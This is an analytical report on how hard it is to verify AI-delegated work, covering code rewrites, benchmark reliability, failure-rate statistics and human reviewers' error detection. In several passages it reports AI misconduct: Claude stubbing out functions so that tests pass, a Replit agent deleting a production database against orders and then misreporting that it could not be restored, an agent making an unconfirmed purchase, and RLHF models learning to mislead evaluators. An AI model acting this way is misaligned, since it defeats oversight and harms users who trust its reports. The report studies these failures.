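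He compared many of the million new lines with the originals, but he did not have to read them all from start to finish. The people who wrote the tests had already done most of the work of checking over the previous five years. A company that wants AI to build something new starts without such tests.

Sumner also had to make sure Claude did not satisfy a check without doing the work. When he asked for code that would compile, Claude removed some errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty stand-ins. The finished version passed every test but introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One came from a Rust command that looks like its Zig counterpart but disappears from the released program, along with any code inside it. Another cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that real projects reached.

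Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model, so he has an interest in the project looking good. Still, Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the new version since June, and he reports that hardly anyone noticed the change. The 11 days also look fast compared with a conventional rewrite. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how one planned for nine months can take more than two years, because the old program keeps gaining features that the new one must copy.

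Tests check a program only on the inputs somebody chose, while a proof can cover every possible input. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression program, into the Lean programming language, passed its tests, and then proved the code correct for all inputs. If this becomes routine, reviewers of such programs will mostly need to check that the proof uses the right definition of "correct".

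### Code that passes tests but that nobody wants

Programmers look for more than correct behaviour in code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined fixes that AI agents wrote for real problems in open-source software. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 such problems, uses automatic tests to check whether a fix works. METR gave 296 AI-written fixes to four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one.

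About half of the fixes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem.

The maintainers also accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written fixes that the projects had merged years before. METR adjusted for this by scoring AI fixes relative to that rate, so a 34% acceptance rate became a score of 50%. The 68% shows that even experienced programmers agree only loosely on what counts as acceptable, and better tests would not remove the review work this creates.

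The study probably understates what AI can do now. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Each agent also had only one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human programmer would usually revise a fix after comments.

Incomplete tests still save a lot of review work. Suppose 60% of an AI's fixes pass the tests and half of those are good enough to merge. A maintainer who reviewed every fix would accept 30% of them, which is 3.3 reviews per accepted fix. Reviewing only the fixes that pass would reduce this to two. This assumes that the tests seldom reject good work, which seems about right here. When maintainers looked at failed fixes for 27 problems, they found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

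### Professional judgement: checking for what is missing

Suppose a client wants to know whether it can cancel a supply contract. A lawyer would spend six hours searching for relevant cases, two hours reading them and two hours writing a memo, so H is ten hours. If an AI system drafts the memo, the lawyer can look up every case it cites in about an hour.

In that hour, the lawyer will catch an invented or misquoted case, but not a recent ruling that the memo left out. To be sure that nothing is missing, the lawyer has to repeat the search and read the results, which takes another eight hours. R is then nine hours, and by the break-even formula (w greater than R/H), delegation saves time only if the lawyer can accept more than 90% of the memos.

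Checking only the citations lowers that threshold to 10%, but then q, the chance of catching an error, is close to zero when the error is a missing case. One option in between is a two-hour search limited to recent rulings from the highest courts, which would bring R to three hours and might find most of the omissions that could change the advice.

A doctor who reviews an AI's diagnosis can read its reasoning in a few minutes, but if the AI never asked about a symptom, the doctor can learn of it only by questioning the patient again.

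Judging strategic advice by its results, instead of reviewing it in detail, works badly when results take years and decisions are few. Suppose a company makes ten acquisitions a year, five on an AI system's advice and five on its managers'. Even if 60% of the AI's choices succeed and only 50% of the managers' do, the company would need nearly 400 acquisitions of each kind, or almost 80 years' worth, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The company will have replaced the AI system long before then, and the old system's record may be of little use in predicting how well the next one performs.

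### Do people delegate what is easiest to check?

If the effort of checking determines where people use AI, they should adopt it first for work that is easy to check. Programmers have adopted it, and many in METR's second experiment on developer speed no longer wanted to work without it. Adoption in formal mathematics has been just as fast. Hales notes that in September 2025 the company Math Inc. still needed people to step in when its AI got stuck formalising the prime number theorem. By May 2026, a group at Meta had used AI to formalise much of 26 textbooks.

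But people also delegate work that is hard to check. OpenAI released more than half of its manuscripts without any Lean code, and Doctronic automates prescription renewals that a doctor could fully check only with blood tests and a medical history. In both cases, the output was cheap enough to produce that the company went ahead anyway.

Even in software, ease of checking may not be the main reason AI does well. Programmers have published vast amounts of code for models to learn from, so AI might be good at programming because of the data rather than the tests. METR's study of maintainers offers a way to separate the two explanations, since it judged the same models on the same problems by both automatic tests and maintainers' approval. If data were the only cause, there would be no obvious reason for test scores to rise faster than approval. Test scores rose faster by 9.6 percentage points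 a year, which fits Wei's argument. However, this is weak evidence at best, because the standard error was 5.5 points, and when METR counted only the best models at each date, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1.

Users' skill is another possible explanation. Programmers tend to be comfortable with new software, and Sumner knew Bun well enough to spend three hours working out translation rules with Claude before Claude wrote any code. But skill is hard to separate from ease of review, because someone who knows a program well can also spot its faults quickly. The same AI output can therefore take one person much longer to check than another.

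## How can anyone know that severe failures are rare?

Test suites, proof checkers and skilled reviewers all make an AI's output easier to check. An organisation that wants to skip the check needs to know how often the AI will do serious damage when its work goes unchecked. It can't work that out from a benchmark score of 95%, which doesn't even show whether the same 5% of tasks would fail if the benchmark were run again.

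### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest being GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran the models as agents on two benchmarks. From GAIA, they used 165 questions that require browsing the web and handling files. From τ-bench, which simulates customer service, they used 26 of the 50 airline tasks, in which an agent issues refunds and changes bookings. They excluded the other 24 because an earlier study had found errors in them.

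Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed the format of the data and asked each agent how confident it was. They measured four dimensions of reliability:

- **Consistency:** whether the agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, each time it does a task.
- **Robustness:** whether it copes with failing tools, changed formats and reworded instructions.
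- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, such as verifying a customer's identity, and how much harm that could do.

The score for consistency of outcomes is the average of (2s − 1)² over all tasks, where s is the share of runs that succeed on a task. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, and 0.04 if three succeed. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and fails the rest scores 1, and its users can learn which tasks to keep for themselves. An agent that solves every task three times out of five is right just as often, but its users can't tell in advance when it will fail.

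Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. Overall reliability, an average of the first three dimensions, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. (Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the average, because a good average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%.)

Consistency improved least, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Models had also become better calibrated, meaning that when they reported 80% confidence, they were right closer to 80% of the time. But a model's average confidence can match its overall success rate even if it can't predict which tasks it will fail. On GAIA, newer models were no better than older ones at predicting this, and some were worse. That matters to anyone who plans to have a person check only the cases where the model reports low confidence.

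The newest models broke far fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the two benchmarks cover only a small part of real work, that they tried only one software set-up per benchmark, and that an AI model judged the rule violations. They accept the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway, but only for models close to perfect. The consistency formula supports this, since an agent with 80% accuracy can have a consistency score as low as 0.36, but one with 99% accuracy can't score below 0.96. Models may therefore become consistent as their accuracy approaches 100%, but their few remaining failures could still be severe.

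Newer models may already do better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. But the test measured quality, so it doesn't show whether the models have become more consistent.

### Long tasks and small error rates

An agent's work often takes many steps, and small error rates compound. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). For the task to succeed 90% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

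Real agents do better than this when they notice their mistakes. An agent that fixes nine out of ten mistakes effectively raises its success rate per step from 99% to 99.9%, which raises its success rate on the whole task from 37% to 90%.

METR, which ran the developer trials described earlier, measures how AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It times human experts on software tasks, has an agent try the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR figures that put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes but its 80% horizon at only 25 minutes.

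Most organisations would want far better than 80% before they stopped checking. METR (2026) gives a formula for the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls with length. GPT-5's two horizons imply a β of about 0.8, which would put its 99% horizon at roughly 30 seconds. A different curve gives a different answer. If every minute of a task carried the same risk of failure, a model with GPT-5's 50% horizon would have a 99% horizon of two minutes. (It would also have an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, so this curve fits GPT-5 less well.)

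Neither figure deserves much trust. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). It does expect the 99% horizon to grow at about the same pace as the other two. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 of the tasks and found that among those that take people 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly increases with length. A curve fitted mostly to longer tasks may therefore be wrong about short ones.

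The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is also an average, since the model is more reliable on some tasks of that length than on others. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user can learn to avoid the tasks it always fails. The mixed ones are more dangerous, because a successful trial run may lead someone to stop checking.

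Horizons have since grown so long that METR has trouble measuring them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that plausible errors in the human times could raise or lower any model's horizon by a factor of 2.3, though they would hardly change how fast horizons are growing.

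In November, METR published new measurements using longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results and adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Models kept improving on tasks that a program can score but remained weaker at judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

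Success on real work also seems to be lower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimated horizons on METR's scale with data that OpenAI and Google released on their internal AI use. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the estimates from the models' scores on another index, which may account for part of the gap. But even if it accounts for most of the gap, a company that takes a horizon from METR's chart may expect much more from an agent than it will get.

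### How many failures are severe?

None of these figures separates harmless failures from ruinous ones. GDPval, the set of office tasks that supplied the costs of doing and reviewing work, offers one of the few estimates of how severe failures are. Patwardhan and colleagues took the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a professional's work and asked other experts how bad they were. The experts rated about 3% of these as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis, a recommendation to commit fraud or an insult to a customer, and about another 26% as bad, meaning unfit for use but not dangerous. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar".

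The 3% is a share of the losing outputs only. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so about 1.8% of all its outputs were catastrophic, or one in 55. If the same share of GPT-5.5's losses were catastrophic, its lower loss rate of 15.1% would make that one in 220. However, a model that fails less often may fail in different ways, and nobody has published severity ratings for the newer models.

The true figure could be higher or lower. The experts didn't rate the outputs that won, and some of those could contain a dangerous error that the first grader missed. But the experts also thought the AI's work was better than the professional's in 23% of the supposed losses, so they often disagreed with the first graders, and a few different judgments could change a figure as small as 3% considerably. They didn't rate the professionals' losing work either, so we can't tell whether a rate of one in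 55 is worse than the rate for people.

Still, an ordinary study can detect a rate of one in 55. A company that wants to stop reviewing work will usually need a much lower rate, which is much harder to establish.

### The rule of three

Suppose an AI system has done a task n times without a severe failure. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that the record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

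(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean trials, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, meaning that if the rate were higher, more than 95% of such sets of n trials would include at least one failure.

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. The table shows how long that takes for the first section's agent, which tidies a customer database every night, and for a supplier that runs the same agent for 1,000 customers.

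| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | One run a night | 1,000 runs a night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 months | 1 night |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 82 years | 30 nights |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 8,200 years | 8 years |

If one of n runs fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so the company would need 47,000 runs instead of 30,000 to support the same claim.

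The rule also implies that the benchmarks provide little evidence about severe failures. Rabanser and colleagues ran 26 airline tasks five times each. If a model had no severe violations in all 130 runs, its true rate could still be 2.3%, or higher because repeated runs of the same task are not independent. In the earlier example with $1 million at stake, one extra severe failure in 3,600 tasks was enough to cancel the saving from delegation. Ruling out a rate that high takes about 11,000 tasks without a severe failure, which is about 54 years of work for a firm that does 200 a year.

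### Driverless cars and aircraft software

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. They asked how far the cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three the cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

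That assumes nobody dies during the tests. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, they will still have fatal crashes, and showing that their rate of fatal crashes is lower would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't establish that the cars are safe before the public starts using them.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has since supplied much of the mileage by carrying paying passengers. By September 2025 it had reported 127 million driverless miles. Even if no one had died in any crash involving its cars, that record would only have shown that the fatality rate was below 2.4 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

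Less severe crashes are more frequent than fatal ones, so their rate can be measured sooner. Waymo researchers (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because such crashes are rare, but even its lower end is a reduction. This is strong evidence that the cars seriously injure fewer people. It is weaker evidence about deaths, because a system could avoid ordinary collisions very well and still have a rare fault that kills people.

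The same kind of evidence is rarely available for office work. Police and insurers record crashes whether a person or a computer was driving, and crashes can be counted per mile driven. But few companies know how often their own staff make severe errors.

Aviation requires far lower failure rates than driving. Rabanser and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target takes three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error. That is over 340,000 years for one copy of the software, or about 340 years for a thousand copies flying at once.

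Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing can establish the very low failure rates such software needs. They also argued that combining several versions of a program does not avoid this problem. If three teams write the same program separately and the aircraft follows the majority, multiplying the three failure rates to get a tiny number is valid only if the programs fail independently. Showing that they do takes about as much testing as showing the tiny rate directly.

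In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini calculated what a failure-free record predicts in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If we consider every failure rate equally plausible before testing, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has a 50% chance of getting through the next year without a failure, and a 90% chance of getting through about the next six weeks.

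This is too pessimistic if there are other grounds for confidence. Someone who has read the code of a simple program, or proved it correct, doesn't start out thinking every failure rate is equally plausible. Nobody can read the workings of a large AI model in this way, so confidence in it has to depend more on the record of its behaviour.

### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes that the system stays the same, future cases resemble past ones, and trials are independent. Delegated AI work often violates all three assumptions.

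Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence about a system expires when its model, documents or tools change, and that the affected parts then need new tests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A company that runs its database agent once a night would collect about 75 trials in that time, enough to rule out a failure rate of 4% if none of them failed. Most updates probably make severe failures rarer, so the old record is still useful, but it can't rule out new kinds of failure in the new model.

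The work can change too. Suppose an agent handles refunds and fails severely only on requests involving foreign currencies, which make up 1% of requests during testing. If the company expands abroad and that share rises to 10%, the overall rate of severe failures becomes ten times as high, even though the agent hasn't changed. This is why Pan and colleagues insist that a claim about reliability has to state the conditions it covers and what counts as a failure.

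When errors are correlated, a record contains fewer independent trials than runs. A supplier that runs one agent for 1,000 customers will collect 30,000 clean runs in a month. But if the customers' databases are much alike, the agent may have met only 300 different situations, each about a hundred times. The record then shows that it mishandles fewer than 1% of situations, which is a far weaker claim than a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. The same problem arises when a second agent checks the first. If each fails 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail together 1 time in 10,000. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together. In the worst case, the pair fails 1% of the time, as often as a single agent.

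Finally, the size of losses matters as well as the number of failures, and losses can be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous ones make up much of the total. If an agent loses $10,000 once in 1,000 runs, $100,000 once in 10,000 and $1 million once in 100,000, each kind of failure adds $10 to the expected cost of a run. After 2,000 runs, the company using it has probably seen a couple of the small losses and neither of the others, so it would estimate the cost at $10 a run when it is really $30. If there is also a $10 million failure that happens once in 200,000 runs, the true cost is $80. The average of past losses is therefore a poor guide, because it is usually too low but becomes much too high after a rare, enormous loss.

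### Stress tests and forecasts

The usual remedy is to look for failures instead of waiting for them. Engineers have long done this with hardware, for example by running parts hot so that they wear out sooner. Pan and colleagues propose similar accelerated tests for AI systems, using reworded requests, injected errors and hostile inputs.

We need far fewer tests if we know which cases can lead to severe failures and test only those. Suppose severe failures can happen only when a customer's account has two owners who disagree, which is true of one case in 1,000. The overall rate of severe failures is then below 1 in 10,000 if the agent fails severely in fewer than a tenth of those cases. About 30 tests on such accounts without a severe failure would show this, compared with 30,000 on the usual mix of cases.

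The 30 stress tests provide no evidence about dangerous situations that nobody thought of. Their results are also hard to turn into a failure rate. Engineers often have a physical model of how much faster a part ages at 80 degrees than at 20, but there is no comparable way to work out how many ordinary requests one very confusing request is equivalent to. Stress testing is therefore much better at finding faults to fix than at proving that few are left.

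Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get an actual forecast out of a limited test. Their method relies on the fact that a model's outputs vary, so that a request which got a safe answer might have got a harmful one. It works roughly as follows:

1. Collect a sample of requests, say 1,000, like those the model will receive in use.
2. For each request, estimate the probability that the model produces the harmful behaviour, even if that probability is tiny.
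3. Look at the highest of these probabilities and how they grow as the sample gets larger.
4. Extend the pattern to the number of requests expected in use.

Suppose the worst request among 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the worst among 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance. The worst among a million may then well be dangerous. Someone applying the rule of three would count all 1,000 requests as clean trials and miss the trend. Jones and colleagues used this kind of extrapolation to forecast behaviours such as giving instructions for dangerous chemicals, for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had sampled.

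This is probably the most promising way around the rule of three, but it requires other assumptions. The pattern at the top of the sample has to continue beyond it, the sampled requests have to resemble real ones, and testers have to know which behaviour they are looking for. Rabanser and colleagues also note that companies that sell access to models don't generally reveal the internal probabilities behind each output. A customer would therefore have to estimate a one-in-a-million chance by asking repeatedly, which brings back the original problem.

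A more modest approach is to count near misses. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that skips the identity check because the caller knows the booking reference. The caller is the customer, so no harm results, but an impostor could use the same gap. Such breaches are more common than actual thefts, so a company can measure how often they happen within weeks. But it can't easily learn how many breaches occur for every theft. Without that ratio, a fall in near misses is encouraging but can't be converted into a rate of severe failures.

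### Incidents without a denominator

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that sells programming tools. The agent deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it not to make changes. It then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would keep development databases separate from production ones.

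Rabanser and colleagues also mention a much less costly incident. A *Washington Post* columnist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs. Operator bought a dozen without getting the columnist's confirmation, and the columnist paid $31 for them.

Both stories prove that a certain kind of failure is possible and suggest what to guard against. In both cases the agent had the power to do something its user had not approved. Rabanser and colleagues believe that the kind of tests they propose would have revealed both weaknesses before release. This is easier to say in hindsight, but neither weakness was unusual, and it is not difficult to test whether an agent obeys an instruction not to delete a database.

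The stories don't show how often such failures happen. One deletion would be alarming if agents like Replit's had worked on live databases 10,000 times by then, but if they had done so 100 million times, it would suggest that they made this mistake less often than many programmers do. The number of failures is also uncertain, because a company that loses data has good reason not to disclose it, while a well-known investor who posts about a loss online makes headlines around the world.

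Trends in incident counts can mislead for the same reason. If reported incidents double in a year while use grows tenfold, the rate has fallen by 80%, even though people who follow the news will think agents are getting worse. It is just as easy to think agents are safe after a year without headlines, which may only mean that few people gave them access to anything important.

Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports only to classify causes, not to calculate rates. They would like incident registries to publish exposure too, such as the number of systems in use, the hours they run or the number of tool calls they make. For the Replit case, the useful figure would be the number of sessions in which an agent could have deleted a live database, including those in which it did not.

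## How well do people catch AI mistakes?

An organisation that can't show severe failures are rare will usually keep a person checking the AI's work. How much this helps depends on q, the chance that the reviewer notices an error when there is one. The cost examples so far set q at 80% for severe errors, but researchers have mostly measured lower rates.

### Why checking differs from doing

In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh describes the *verification burden*, the time and mental energy people spend working out whether AI output is accurate and appropriate. It is much less obvious when to stop checking a briefing than when to stop writing one, because writers usually know when they have finished, while a reviewer doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. A reviewer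 who finds nothing after an hour still can't tell whether the briefing is right or they checked the wrong pages.

People also know their own work better. Feigh cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies that found people remember what they produced far better than what they only read. An analyst who built a sales forecast probably remembers which figures were guesses, while someone reviewing an AI's forecast has to find them. The reviewer gets little help from the writing, because AI sounds equally confident whether its work is good or bad, and readers tend to believe text that is easy to read.

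If a reviewer finds an error, someone has to correct it and check the correction. A review that finds no errors can feel like wasted time, though the reviewer is still responsible for the result. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), one engineer describes working harder with AI than without it, because they are accountable for the code and so have to read it line by line.

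### Why reviewers miss errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that the bias affects both experts and novices, both teams and individuals, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

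*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strongly AI suggestions can bias radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and users might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong so often.

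But rarer errors can be harder to catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport screeners look for weapons in bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did. Some of these misses were hasty keypresses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect of rarity largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer.

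Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms that showed cancer to a clinic's ordinary workload, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30% of them. They missed 12% when half of the mammograms in a session showed cancer. Hasty key presses are a less likely explanation for misses by radiologists at work. People therefore probably catch a smaller share of errors from an AI system that seldom fails than they do in experiments with many planted errors.

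Better AI can also lead people to put in less effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 résumés each, and randomly gave some recruiters a more accurate AI than others. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and made less accurate assessments than recruiters with the worse AI.

### What people catch in practice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, tested whether training in AI protects doctors from its mistakes. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, each physician diagnosed six cases and could consult, change or ignore suggestions from ChatGPT. Physicians who received only correct suggestions scored 84.9%, while those who received wrong suggestions on three of the six cases scored 73.3%. If the wrong suggestions affected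 only the cases where they appeared, accuracy on those cases fell by about 23 percentage points.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions before and after seeing an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% overall, but it fell in the cases where CORA was wrong, which we can separate out using the published counts. CORA gave a wrong answer in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians were right in 48 of those 92 before they saw CORA's answer, and in only 31, about a third, afterwards.

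By these counts, CORA alone was right in 87.5% of decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher if they had always accepted its answer, but they would have caught none of its errors.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found the same pattern in a much larger study. They had 416 online workers answer 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, and took the most common of three people's answers to each. Without help, people were right on 36.7% of the questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong. When Sonnet suggested three possible answers with reasons, people were right on only 20.6%. With these suggestions, people did better on the questions Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. A company that tracked only average accuracy would not notice that its reviewers had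 become worse at correcting the AI.

These rates may be too low for ordinary work, because Shi and colleagues picked datasets that were hard for AI and the workers were not professionals. The researchers also warn that the comparison doesn't prove that the assistance caused the change.

Professionals did somewhat better in *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in the system's output and wrongly objected to 10% of its correct ratings.

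How many mistakes reviewers catch also depends on the kind of error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in three audits of AI-written medical notes. In one study it cites, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists looking for missing words in reports caught 61.8% on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. The detection rate, q, can therefore differ widely between reviewers with the same job title.

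Some omissions don't matter. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts, six of which left something out. When six physicians wrote the same notes by hand, they left out the same items 58% of the time. One draft also recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed these, but the least experienced left them in.

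### Errors that look right

Many AI developers train models partly by having people compare answers and making the kind people prefer more likely. If people sometimes prefer a convincing wrong answer, the model may learn to be convincing instead of correct.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts or its solutions to programming problems. The training made the model no better at either task, but evaluators accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests an evaluator was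 likely to try. Evaluators might have caught more of these errors with more time.

Later studies suggest that models can produce errors like these without special training. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a fault. Participants readily noticed faults that made the code fail its checks but often missed those that didn't, and many were highly confident in the faulty code. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of the fault but misread it.

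Citations can make an error convincing too. Chanda and colleagues asked each physician whether CORA's sources supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source supported CORA. These numbers are small, and the cause may partly run the other way, since a physician who already found CORA's answer plausible may have read the source more generously. Still, they suggest that adding sources may not solve the problem.

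### When people and AI do better together

People and AI can correct each other's errors if they make different ones. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people working without help scored 62.5% and Sonnet scored 65.3%, but at least one of them was right on 78.0% of questions. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score almost 13 points higher than Sonnet. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and types of assistance. Even with the best rule for combining answers in each case, the results were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better source alone.

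In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The pair tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is a concern for human review because AI keeps improving relative to most reviewers.

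Agarwal and colleagues found a similar problem in 2023 with about 180 radiologists. The AI system was more accurate than most of them, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, partly because they gave its advice too little weight. Reviewers can therefore err by rejecting correct output as well as by accepting wrong output. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes a study of AI that extracted hospital quality data. When the AI and a person disagreed, the AI was right in nearly half of the cases.

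*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a clear success, though more for AI advice than for human checking. In a randomised trial, pathologists read samples with and without AI. In 9.1% of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, a pathologist who had been wrong without AI was right with it. The AI's prediction was wrong in only 2.3% of readings, so the pathologists would have gained far more correct readings than they lost even if they had followed every wrong prediction.

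*A large language model for complex cardiology care* provides stronger evidence that checking works. General cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, a medical AI system. The researchers found that the cardiologists usually identified such statements and made fewer errors overall in their assessments when they used AMIE. Many of the false statements were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex.

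People have been even better at catching errors in notes from speech-recognition software. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words may be easier to spot than fluent but false sentences because they often make no sense in context.

### Designs that raise detection

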